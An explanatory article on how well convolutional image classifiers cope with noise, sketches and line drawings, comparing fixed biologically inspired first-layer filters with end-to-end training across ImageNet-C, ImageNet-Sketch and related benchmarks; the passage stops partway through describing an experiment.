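# Robustness of image classifiers to noise, silhouettes and line drawings, with and without built-in early filters

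## Image classifiers, corrupted images and images that show only shape

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs the name of a category, such as "tortoise" or "acoustic guitar". From 2012 into the early 2020s the dominant kind was the convolutional neural network, which passes the picture through many stages of filters learned from labelled photographs. These networks can match people on ordinary photographs but fall well short of them on altered ones. Heavy noise can cut a standard network's accuracy by more than half, and line drawings can cut it even further. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found people recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs.

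Researchers agree that the weakness exists but disagree about its source. Some attribute it to the network's earliest filters and would set these in advance to resemble those of the eye and early visual cortex. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, reported that doing so produced gains of around 20 to 35% on new kinds of test image. More recently, Freeman (2026), in *Making neural networks more neural*, welcomed a network by Kang and colleagues that has a hard-wired first layer and performs well on sketches after training on photographs. Other researchers would instead alter the training photographs, and still others doubt that early filters could ever enable a network to recognise whole shapes.

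### How a convolutional network works

The network's input is a grid of numbers. A common picture size is 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels, and each pixel has three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Here the numbers range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, or weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products. Then it slides the filter along and does the same again, until it has covered the picture. For a filter $w$ and a picture $x$, the response at position $(i,j)$ is

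$$r(i,j)=\sum_{u,v} w(u,v)\,x(i+u,\,j+v).$$

This operation is called convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 filter whose rows are each −1, 0, 1 gives a response of 0 over a patch of even brightness, because the products cancel. Over a vertical boundary where brightness jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, each row contributes 0.6 and the response is 1.8. The filter therefore turns a picture into a map of its vertical edges. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the standard test model in much of this research, has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels in its first layer and produces one map for each.

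Between layers, a simple nonlinear step typically sets negative responses to zero. Each later layer then slides its own filters over the previous layer's maps, so responses deeper in the network depend on combinations of edges over larger regions of the image. The last layer gives each category a score, and the network outputs the category with the highest score.

At the start of training the weights are random. The training procedure runs labelled photographs through the network, computes a loss that is large when the correct label received a low score, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, write this in a form that also makes clear what it means to fix a filter. Let $g$ be the bottom layer or layers, with weights $\delta$, and $f$ the rest of the network,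 with weights $\theta$. Ordinary training looks for

$$\min_{\delta,\,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\big[\,\ell\big(f(g(X;\delta);\theta),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $X$ is a picture, $y$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. A network trained this way is an end-to-end network, because the photographs determine all its weights, those of the first filters included. To fix the front end, the designer chooses $\delta$ beforehand and the training procedure minimises over $\theta$ alone.

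In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first block of an existing network with a fixed one that imitates the primary visual cortex, then trained the layers behind it in the usual way. Most fixed filters in such work are either Gabor filters, which respond to edges of one orientation and scale, or difference-of-Gaussians filters, which respond to local contrast.

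A fixed front end is an architectural prior, an assumption about images that the designer builds into the network before training. Its disadvantage is that it may discard useful information before any trained layer receives it, such as the fine colour texture that separates two breeds of terrier in the training photographs. An end-to-end network can learn filters for that texture.

### In and out of distribution

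Training rewards whatever lowers the loss on the training photographs. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. The shapes of the shell and feet distinguish them, but so does the background, because people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea. A network that relies on blue water will do well on new photographs from the same source. A test on such photographs is in-distribution, and the network's score on it is its clean accuracy. A test is out-of-distribution when its images differ in kind from the training images, so a shortcut like blue water may stop working.

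Most of the networks discussed here were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and colleagues note that its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A drawing is therefore out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet, except in a few categories, such as "triceratops", that include renditions anyway. A noisy photograph is out-of-distribution in a narrower way, because only the pixel values change while the object, its pose and its background stay the same.

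### Noise and spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. It is low in the gradual shading of a sky and high in fine textures such as fur and gravel. A low-pass filter blurs an image, removing the fine texture and keeping the gradual shading.

Three kinds of noise recur in the experiments. Here $x$ is the original pixel value and $x'$ is the noisy one. Noisy values below 0 are set to 0, and those above 1 are set to 1.

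- Gaussian noise: $x' = x + n$, where $n$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- Uniform noise: $x' = x + n$, where every value of $n$ between $-w$ and $w$ is equally likely. Its standard deviation is $w/\sqrt{3}$, so $w = 0.52$ is about as strong as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$.
- Salt-and-pepper noise: $x' = 0$ with probability $p/2$, $x' = 1$ with probability $p/2$, and otherwise $x' = x$.

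The noise is drawn independently for each pixel. Gaussian noise also doesn't depend on the pixel's original brightness, and the survey *Data Augmentation in Classification and Segmentation* includes this property in its definition of Gaussian noise.

With $p = 0.2$, salt-and-pepper noise hits about 0.2 × 50,176 ≈ 10,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture. Roughly 5,000 turn black and 5,000 white. The other 40,000 keep exactly the value they had, whereas Gaussian noise shifts almost every pixel a little. That sounds mild until one counts patches. The chance that all nine pixels under a 3 × 3 filter escape is 0.8⁹, or 13%. For the 49 pixels under one of ResNet-50's first filters it is less than 1 in 50,000, so hardly any first-layer response in the whole network comes from clean data. (Experimenters differ a good deal in how far they go. The tests in *A deep neural network model of the primate superior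 colliculus*, a study of emotion recognition, stopped at 10% of pixels.)

The edge filter above illustrates why the choice of filter might matter. Six of its nine weights are 1 or −1, so Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ makes its response fluctuate with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{6} \approx 0.73$. The edge produces a response of 1.8, about 2.4 times as much. If the filter is stretched to six rows, a long edge produces 3.6 against noise of 1.04, a ratio of about 3.5. The taller filter averages out more of the noise, but it responds more weakly to edges shorter than six pixels, so it loses fine detail.

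Noise that is independent at each pixel has equal power at all spatial frequencies, while photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. The noise therefore obscures fine detail before broad structure. Blur also removes fine detail, so a network that depends on high frequencies is vulnerable to both. This is the basis for arguing that an early filter should pass on less high-frequency content. Line drawings fit this account less neatly, because a thin pen stroke contains high frequencies even when the shape it traces is large.

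### Altered photographs and real drawings

The main test of corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by running software over ImageNet's validation photographs, the ones held back from training. It has 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper;
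- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images are also slightly corrupted by compression. They discourage training on the 15 corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles alterations it hasn't seen, but they allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise.

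Hendrycks and colleagues used blur to test whether corruptions made in software tell us much about those caused by cameras and weather. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on the synthetic corruptions correlates with performance on these photographs.

It is harder to tell what test sets of drawings contain, because their names do not make clear how the images were made. ImageNet-Sketch consists of real drawings. Wang and colleagues searched Google for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 category names, restricted the search to black-and-white images, and deleted irrelevant results by hand. They aimed for 50 images per category, 50,000 in total, and added flipped and rotated copies where too few remained. None of the sketches has a counterpart among the photographs, so pose, background and drawing style all change at once. Some sketches are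 more than bare outlines and evidently keep some texture. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, labelled a sketched Afghan hound as a mop, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the drawn fur's resemblance to the head of a mop.

ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, also consists of real renditions, 30,000 of them in 200 of the ImageNet categories. Most came from Flickr searches for words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "line drawing"; paid annotators and then graduate students removed the mistakes. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) points out that ImageNet-R does not separate its styles, so a classifier's score on drawings cannot be distinguished from its score on plush toys. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, after removal of mirrored duplicates, all-black images and one wrongly collected category, "pirate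 ship". Gains on the two sets therefore partly reflect the same images.

Salvador and Oberman (2022) made the ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing datasets by converting ImageNet photographs with software, so neither contains drawings by people. They used a generative adversarial network, a type of trained image generator, for the cartoons and a simpler image-processing routine that imitates coloured pencil for the drawings. Every object keeps its photographic proportions, pose and surroundings, and the pencil version keeps colour too. In construction, the datasets are closer to ImageNet-C, which Salvador and Oberman name as their inspiration, than to ImageNet-Sketch.

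| Test set | Origin of the images | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs altered by software | Photographs with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | ImageNet photographs altered by software | Photographs in a cartoon style |
| ImageNet-Drawing | ImageNet photographs altered by software | Photographs in a coloured-pencil style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Web searches | Real black-and-white sketches, some with shading or texture |
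| ImageNet-R | Flickr, plus drawings from ImageNet-Sketch | Real art, toys, sculpture and line drawings, mixed together |

ImageNet-Drawing contains photographs that software has made to look like drawings, whereas ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) reports that a standard ResNet-50 did poorly on both, with 20.9% accuracy on ImageNet-Drawing and 23.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. Adding a fixed front end modelled on the retina and visual cortex raised accuracy on ImageNet-Drawing to 33.9%, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell slightly to 22.7%. A claim that a method "generalises to drawings" can therefore depend heavily on which set was used to test it.

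None of the five sets consists of strictly shape-only images, meaning silhouettes, bare contours or plain line drawings. Researchers have made smaller collections of these, such as the ten-category CIFAR-10G.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring category is the right one. It should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. With $K$ equally common categories, chance is $1/K$, which is 0.1% for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-Sketch and 10% for the ten of CIFAR-10G. AlexNet's 12% on ImageNet-Sketch, as measured by Wang and colleagues, is poor but 120 times the chance level, whereas 12% on ten categories would be barely above chance.

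Many papers plot accuracy against the severity of a corruption and summarise the curve by the area under it, usually divided by the width of the severity range to give an average accuracy. This summary depends on where the range ends. For example, if network A scores 90, 70, 40, 20 and 10% at five evenly spaced noise levels, starting with no noise, and network B scores 80, 72, 55, 35 and 20%, the averages (joining the points with straight lines) are 45% for A and 53% for B. Over the first two levels alone, the averages are 80% for A and 76% for B, which reverses the ranking.

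Networks differ in their accuracy on clean images, so researchers often want to know how much accuracy a network loses on altered images as well as how much it has left. One measure is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean images. With few categories, it is better to subtract chance accuracy from both figures first. A network that drops from 90% to 10% on ten categories keeps a ninth of its accuracy by the simple ratio, even though it now does no better than chance. With 1,000 categories, chance is so low that the correction hardly matters.

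Hendrycks and Dietterich work with error rates instead. For each corruption $c$ they add up a network's errors $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE; lower is better and AlexNet scores 100. The relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error from every term before dividing, so it measures only the deterioration. (Research groups have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes, so small differences between papers mean little.)

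The two measures can rank two networks in opposite orders. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7, so it makes far fewer mistakes on corrupted images. But its relative mCE is 105.0, so it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the apparent progress in robustness between the two was progress in ordinary accuracy. The measures agree when ResNet-50 is compared with DenseNet-121, which has a higher clean error (25.6%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

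Fixed front ends usually lower accuracy on clean images, and this alone can make a network look robust, because it has less accuracy to lose. A network that guesses at random, for example, loses none under any corruption. A similar effect appears in the results of Hendrycks and colleagues for adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small, deliberately misleading changes. Their standard ResNet-50 classifies 92.1% of ordinary photographs and 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly, a gap of 56.0 points. The adversarially trained network gets 74.9% and 31.4%, a gap of 43.5 points. Its ratio of ImageNet-R accuracy to photograph accuracy is also higher (42% against 39%), but it recognises fewer of the ImageNet-R renditions than the standard network.

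Piper and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with two versions that have fixed front ends. The front end of VOneResNet50 is modelled on the primary visual cortex, and EVResNet50 adds a model of the retina and of the relay between the retina and the cortex. The results are clear in some cases and unclear in others. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed in brackets by that accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy on clean images.

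| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C noise | ImageNet-C weather | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 29.2% (38.7%) | 36.1% (47.9%) | 23.3% (30.9%) |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9% | 35.9% (49.2%) | 32.6% (44.7%) | 23.1% (31.7%) |
| EVResNet50 | 70.4% | 39.6% (56.3%) | 30.6% (43.5%) | 22.7% (32.2%) |

The networks with fixed front ends do better on noise and worse on weather, whether measured by plain accuracy or by the ratio of that accuracy to clean accuracy. On ImageNet-Sketch, the order of the three networks reverses between the two measures. The front ends' higher ratios there may mean that they improved generalisation to sketches, but the ratio could also rise without any new ability. A network that loses fine detail presumably fails first on photographs from categories that only fine detail can separate, and it was probably already failing on sketches of those categories.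 Clean accuracy would then fall while accuracy on sketches barely moved, which is the pattern in the table. The ratio is also less meaningful for ImageNet-Sketch than for ImageNet-C, where both accuracies come from the same photographs. A gain in plain accuracy on the altered images, despite lower clean accuracy, is much stronger evidence that a front end improves robustness.

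## The case for fixing a network's first filters in advance

End-to-end training does very little to determine which features a network uses. In the tortoise and sea turtle example, using the background can lower the loss just as well as using the animal's shape. A network has millions of adjustable weights, so many different sets of filters will fit the same photographs, and most of them need not resemble anything in human vision.

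Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, three psychologists at the University of Bristol, developed this argument in two papers. *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust* (2019) sets it out in four pages, and *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (2020) reports the experiments in full. Malhotra and Bowers had already reached a similar diagnosis with the same kind of altered photographs in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*.

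People recognise objects mainly by shape, even when colour, size or texture would also identify them. They may have learned from experience that shape is reliable, or the visual system may favour shape from the start. A network's preference for shape could likewise come from its training images or its architecture. Earlier work had shown that networks learn to use shape when it is the best predictor in the training set. Malhotra and colleagues therefore asked what happens when shape and some other feature both predict the category. If the architecture favoured shape, the network should still use shape.

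As a remedy, Malhotra and colleagues propose setting the first filters in advance instead of training them. Edges and bars occur in every scene, so detectors for them could evolve regardless of which objects an animal will later need to recognise. In support, they cite experiments in which the orderly arrangement of edge-detecting cells in V1 appeared in animals that had never seen anything. These experiments show that an animal's vision can start from ready-made filters, but they don't establish that a network's must. Evolution also fits a visual system to data, though over a far wider range of scenes than any photograph collection contains, so the same reasoning would support filters that a network learned once from very broad data and then kept.

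### One pixel that predicts the category

For their experiments, Malhotra and colleagues altered CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 6,000 images in each. They enlarged the photographs from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels and added one of three masks, each of which carried information about the category:

- Salt-and-pepper mask: salt-and-pepper noise with a different $p$ for each category, between 0.03 and 0.06.
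- Additive mask: each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, shifted by a random amount between $\mu-4$ and $\mu+4$. Every category had its own $\mu$, between −50 and 50.
- Single pixel: one pixel out of 50,176 took a new colour. Its position and colour varied a little from image to image, around averages that depended on the category.

Every image still showed the object's shape. The networks were the 16-layer VGG-16 and the 101-layer ResNet-101, both convolutional. Both had been trained to classify ImageNet images before they were given the altered photographs, but training them from scratch gave much the same results.

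Each network was then given three tests. The images had their own category's mask in the "Same" test, another category's mask in "Diff", and no mask in "NoPix". A network that classified by shape would do about equally well on all three.

Both networks were almost perfect on "Same" and fell nearly to the 10% chance level on "NoPix", although ResNet-101 kept somewhat more accuracy than VGG-16 when the mask was a single pixel. With the salt-and-pepper and single-pixel masks, accuracy on "Diff" was at or below chance. A network that had learned nothing about the objects would still guess right one time in ten, so one that scores below chance must be consistently following the misleading mask, for example by classifying an aeroplane with the horse's pixel as a horse.

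Salt-and-pepper noise can identify a category, even though people can hardly tell the masks apart, because the enlarged images have enough pixels to make the count of altered pixels reliable. If the ten values of $p$ were evenly spaced, neighbouring categories would differ by about 170 altered pixels per image, while the standard deviation within a category is about 46. At the original 32 × 32 size, the difference would be three or four pixels and the standard deviation nearly seven. Malhotra and colleagues found that the mask was a much weaker cue at that size, and they had to strengthen it before the effect returned.

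Two further experiments with VGG-16 tested whether networks rely on the pixel only when their training doesn't require them to learn anything else. In the first, photographs in three categories contained a predictive pixel, and those in the other seven were unaltered. The network reached nearly 90% accuracy on the seven, so it had evidently learned useful features of objects. On the other three it scored nearly 100% with the pixel and below chance without it. In the second experiment, the network trained on unaltered photographs until it reached nearly 90% accuracy, then trained on photographs with the pixel. Afterwards it scored 0% on "Diff" and close to chance on "NoPix". Training on the photographs with the pixel had erased what the network learned from the unaltered ones, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

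A pixel that is always there is an unusually strong cue, so Malhotra and colleagues also left it out of some of the training images. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, VGG-16 scored about 70% on images without it, compared with about 90% for a network that had never seen the pixel. Accuracy rose as the pixel became rarer, but it was still below 90% when only 70% of the training images had one. Some of this shortfall may arise because only the training images without the pixel require the network to learn about objects, and networks trained on fewer images do worse anyway.

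Standard remedies for overfitting (dropout, batch normalisation and weight decay) did not change the main result. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, even lowered accuracy in the experiment with the intermittent pixel.

These results are strong evidence against a built-in preference for shape in standard networks, but weaker evidence about networks trained on ordinary photographs, which have no perfect cue deliberately added. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered their cue, but point out that popular image collections also have biases that a network could exploit in the same way. They also note that a network can learn shape when shape is the best predictor available.

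### Gaussian, difference-of-Gaussians and Gabor filters

Each filter that designers usually put in a front end has a formula with a few adjustable parameters. In the formulas below, $x$ and $y$ are distances in pixels from the filter's centre.

The Gaussian low-pass filter is a weighted average of a pixel and its neighbours:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

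A Gaussian blur has one parameter, $\sigma$, which sets its width. The blur multiplies the contrast of stripes with a spatial frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2)$. With $\sigma=2$, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 73% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1%. The standard deviation of noise that is independent at each pixel falls to $1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$ of its original value, or about 14% when $\sigma=2$.

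A difference-of-Gaussians filter subtracts a wide blur from a narrow one. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, in *Neural Echos*, use a version that one can write as

$$D(x,y)=\frac{A_c}{\rho^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\rho^2\sigma^2}\right)-A_s\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the width of the surround, and $\rho$, which is less than 1, is the ratio of the centre's width to the surround's. The constants $A_c$ and $A_s$ scale the filter so that its positive weights add up to 0.5 and its negative weights to −0.5. These cancel over an even patch, giving a response of zero, so the filter removes broad shading. It also removes the finest detail, because its centre is a small blur. A bright spot on a dark background gives a positive response, and reversing all the signs produces a filter for dark spots. The retina has cells of both kinds. For a filter $k$ pixels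 wide, Babaiee and colleagues set $\sigma\approx\frac{k}{4}\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/(-\ln\rho)}$. With $k=9$ and $\rho=0.4$, $\sigma$ is about 2.15 pixels and the radius of the positive centre is 1.8 pixels.

The Gabor filter adds orientation. Malhotra and colleagues give it in complex form, the real part of which is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x_\theta^2+\gamma^2y_\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x_\theta}{\lambda}+\psi\right),$$

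$$x_\theta=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y_\theta=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta.$$

The cosine draws stripes and the exponential fades them out with distance from the centre. The parameters work as follows:

- $\theta$ rotates the stripes.
- $\lambda$ is the wavelength, the distance in pixels from one stripe to the next.
- $\psi$ is the phase, which shifts the stripes under the envelope. At $\psi=0$ a positive stripe sits in the middle and the filter responds to a bright bar. At $\psi=\pi/2$ the middle is a boundary between a positive and a negative stripe, and the filter responds to an edge.
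- $\sigma$ is the width of the envelope across the stripes.
- $\gamma$ is the aspect ratio. At $\gamma=1$ the envelope is round, and at $\gamma=0.5$ it is twice as long in the direction of the stripes.

Neuroscientists usually describe a V1 cell by its bandwidth $b$ rather than by $\sigma$. Bandwidth is the range of spatial frequencies to which the cell gives at least half its maximum response, measured in octaves, where each octave is a doubling. The envelope of a Gabor filter limits this range to $\sqrt{2\ln 2}/(2\pi\sigma)$ cycles per pixel on either side of the central frequency, $1/\lambda$. Setting the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one equal to $2^b$ gives

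$$\sigma=\frac{\lambda}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}}\cdot\frac{2^b+1}{2^b-1}.$$

A designer can therefore choose any two of $\sigma$, $\lambda$ and $b$, and the formula determines the third. With $\sigma=8$ pixels, the formula becomes $\lambda\approx 42.7\,(2^b-1)/(2^b+1)$.

| Bandwidth (octaves) | $(2^b-1)/(2^b+1)$ | Wavelength | Stripe spacings with at least half the maximum response |
|---|---|---|---|
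| 1.0 | 0.333 | 14 pixels | 11 to 21 pixels |
| 1.8 | 0.554 | 24 pixels | 15 to 53 pixels |
| 2.6 | 0.717 | 31 pixels | 18 to 108 pixels |

When the envelope size is fixed, a larger bandwidth means a longer wavelength. The filter with a 14-pixel wavelength fits about two full cycles within two standard deviations of its centre. The filter with a 31-pixel wavelength fits only about one, so it looks more like a single broad bar or edge than a set of stripes.

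### VGG-16 with a fixed first layer

Malhotra and colleagues then replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters, in eight orientations, four phases and two aspect ratios. All the filters in a given network had the same wavelength and bandwidth. Across networks, the wavelength ranged from 3 to 8 pixels, and the bandwidth was 1, 1.4 or 1.8 octaves, in line with measurements from macaque monkeys. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights. The images were greyscale and stayed at 32 × 32 pixels.

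The fixed filters removed most of the dependence on the masks. At a wavelength of 5 pixels, accuracy was about the same across "Same", "Diff" and "NoPix", although the additive mask still had some effect. Bandwidth hardly mattered. Malhotra and colleagues had concluded from the same pattern in 2019 that the form of the filters matters, not the exact values of their parameters.

With the salt-and-pepper and single-pixel masks, scores on the three tests became similar only once the filters' wavelength reached 4 or 5 pixels. This may be because filters with longer wavelengths respond less to single pixels. By a rough calculation, with a bandwidth of 1.4 octaves and a round envelope, one fully bright pixel at the centre of a filter with a wavelength of 3 pixels produces about 30% of the response that perfectly matching stripes would. This falls to about 11% at a wavelength of 5 pixels and 5%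 at 8 pixels. Later layers could in principle amplify such a small signal, but ordinary variation between photographs would often obscure it. The first filters of a standard VGG-16 are only 3 × 3 pixels, so training can easily turn one into a detector for isolated dots.

The comparison across wavelengths is also the best-controlled evidence in the paper, because only the wavelength of the Gabor filters changes. The main tests of the standard networks used enlarged images, often in colour, and networks pretrained on ImageNet. The fixed-filter networks differed in all these respects, so the Gabor filters may not account for the whole difference in results. However, standard networks trained from scratch on 32 × 32 images did still depend on the additive mask and the single pixel.

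The idea that these networks fail because they use fine detail fits their trouble with the additive mask less well. The random part of that mask had the same strength in every category. Only $\mu$ differed, a uniform change in brightness, which has the lowest possible spatial frequency. Gabor filters suppress this change because their positive and negative weights nearly cancel, not because they blur the image. Some of it may get through at the image's border, where a filter extends past the edge and a brighter image contrasts more with the margin.

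With fixed Gabor filters, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 dropped from a standard result of around 95% to around 70% for wavelengths of 4 pixels or more. Malhotra and colleagues name three likely causes: the loss of colour, the restriction to one wavelength and bandwidth at a time, and the removal of unstructured fine detail. They argue that the drop shows how much standard networks rely on features that people ignore, and that it should not count against the Gabor filters. Only the third cause supports this reading. People see colour, and V1 has cells tuned to many scales, so a network without either has lost information that human vision uses. The filters were also very coarse for such small pictures. A 4-pixel wavelength fits only eight cycles across a 32-pixel image, equivalent to a 28-pixel wavelength in a 224-pixel photograph.

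Lower accuracy on clean images does not explain the benefit of fixed filters. In one experiment, the standard VGG-16 scored 0% on images with a misleading pixel, while the fixed-filter networks scored far higher. The filters protect against one class of shortcut. Malhotra and colleagues say that the filters do not give the network a preference for shape, and that a predictive feature large enough to pass through them would still displace shape. The sea behind a turtle is such a feature. The experiments did not include drawings or silhouettes, which the group tested later.

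### Filters that networks learn on their own

Supporters of end-to-end training can reply that fixed filters are unnecessary because networks learn similar ones. For example, many of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters look like Gabor filters. If training on photographs is enough to produce such filters, fixing them in advance makes the network less flexible without any benefit.

Babaiee and colleagues found a similar resemblance to the retina. They examined the filters of nine types of network trained on ImageNet, some of which use depthwise convolution. In a depthwise convolution, each filter slides over only one of the previous layer's maps, and a separate step combines the results. Many of the depthwise filters had a centre and surround of opposite signs, like a difference-of-Gaussians filter. When an algorithm sorted the filters into three groups by similarity, one group had positive centres,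 another had negative centres and the third held everything else. The proportions barely changed with the size of the network.

Babaiee and colleagues did not find this retina-like pattern in the ordinary convolutions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201. VGG-16 is the network whose first layer the Bristol group fixed. The pattern also did not clearly appear in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which Babaiee and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small images and few categories. Training on photographs can therefore produce retina-like filters, but only with a suitable architecture and, apparently, a rich enough training set.

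Difference-of-Gaussians filters can also serve as starting weights. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 76.17% to 76.74% for the network ConvNeXt, from 76.06% to 76.40% for HorNet and from 64.00% to 66.34% for ConvMixer. On CIFAR-10, it made little or no difference. Starting weights constrain a network much less than fixed ones, because training can replace them as soon as another filter lowers the loss.

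Earlier work reduced the thousands of depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a 2023 network, to eight basic types. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes all eight mathematically. Six measure the change in brightness between neighbouring points, horizontally or vertically, after a slight blur. One sharpens the image, and one is a plain Gaussian blur. Lindeberg and his co-authors then trained the network on ImageNet with every depthwise filter frozen as one of the eight.

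| Depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| All learned | 82.79% |
| Frozen, eight types taken from trained networks | 82.70% |
| Frozen, eight mathematical models of those types | 82.55% |
| Mathematical models with trainable widths | 82.61% |

Fixing the filters lowered accuracy by at most a quarter of a point, compared with about 25 points in the Bristol experiments. This weakens the claim that fixed filters must reduce accuracy on clean images, and it also shows how close learned filters can come to simple formulas. But the experiment doesn't quite test a fixed front end. The depthwise filters come after an initial layer that cuts the photograph into 4 × 4 patches, and that layer remained trainable. Lindeberg and colleagues also chose where each type of filter went by examining a fully trained network, so the frozen version still relied partly on end-to-end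 learning. And the eight filters blur very little, by about one grid step or less, whereas the Gabor filters in VGG-16 worked by discarding fine detail. The accuracies are for ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether the frozen network copes any better with noise.

Training already produces some biological-looking filters, but Malhotra and colleagues at Bristol point out that AlexNet's first layer also contains many filters unlike anything in the visual cortex. If even a few of these respond to fine, unstructured detail, later layers can use that detail as a shortcut. Restricting the network to biological-looking filters can prevent this in a way that merely adding them does not.

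Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, measured how common the fine-detail filters are. As in an electrode experiment on real cells, they showed a trained network striped patches in ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases, and recorded which frequency each unit responded to most. They tested the units in whichever layer best predicted recordings from macaque V1. A large share preferred the highest frequency tested, 56 cycles per image, which puts the stripes 4 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image. Relatively few V1 cells prefer such fine stripes.

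The same study gives some support to the view that training can fix this. Kong and colleagues scored how closely the preferred frequencies of a network's units matched those of V1 cells. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for the smaller ResNet-18, though the second difference is small relative to the standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. The adversarially trained networks still had many units tuned to the finest stripes. Across 40 networks, those with a closer match tended to resist adversarial changes better (a correlation of 0.54). This is consistent with the case for V1-like filters, but a correlation can't show that the filters cause the resistance, and adversarial changes are a different problem from noise or line drawings.

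A middle course between fixing the filters and leaving them entirely to training is to constrain the network's architecture. Malhotra and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others in which a network had a narrow bottleneck near its start, modelled on the limited capacity of the optic nerve. Training it on photographs produced retina-like filters followed by Gabor-like ones. Malhotra and colleagues thought it an open question whether such a network would also ignore a predictive pixel.

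## Fixed filters tested on noise, silhouettes, contours and line drawings

A network that ignores a planted pixel may still fail to recognise a noisy photograph or a drawing. In the Bristol group's next study, Evans and colleagues trained networks on ordinary photographs with no planted cue, then tested them on corruptions and shape-only images that were not used in training. The study appeared as a preprint in February 2021 and in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2022. The first preprint differs from the later versions because a September 2021 revision replaced the results for one back end, VGG-19, with results for ResNet-50.

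The training images were CIFAR-10 photographs, converted to grey and enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels. None of them had added noise. Evans and colleagues compared five front ends:

- Learned: the back end's own first layer, trained with the rest of the network.
- Low-pass: fixed Gaussian blurs.
- DoG: fixed difference-of-Gaussians filters.
- Gabor: fixed Gabor filters.
- DoG then Gabor: both kinds of fixed filter in sequence, in the order in which the retina and V1 process an image.

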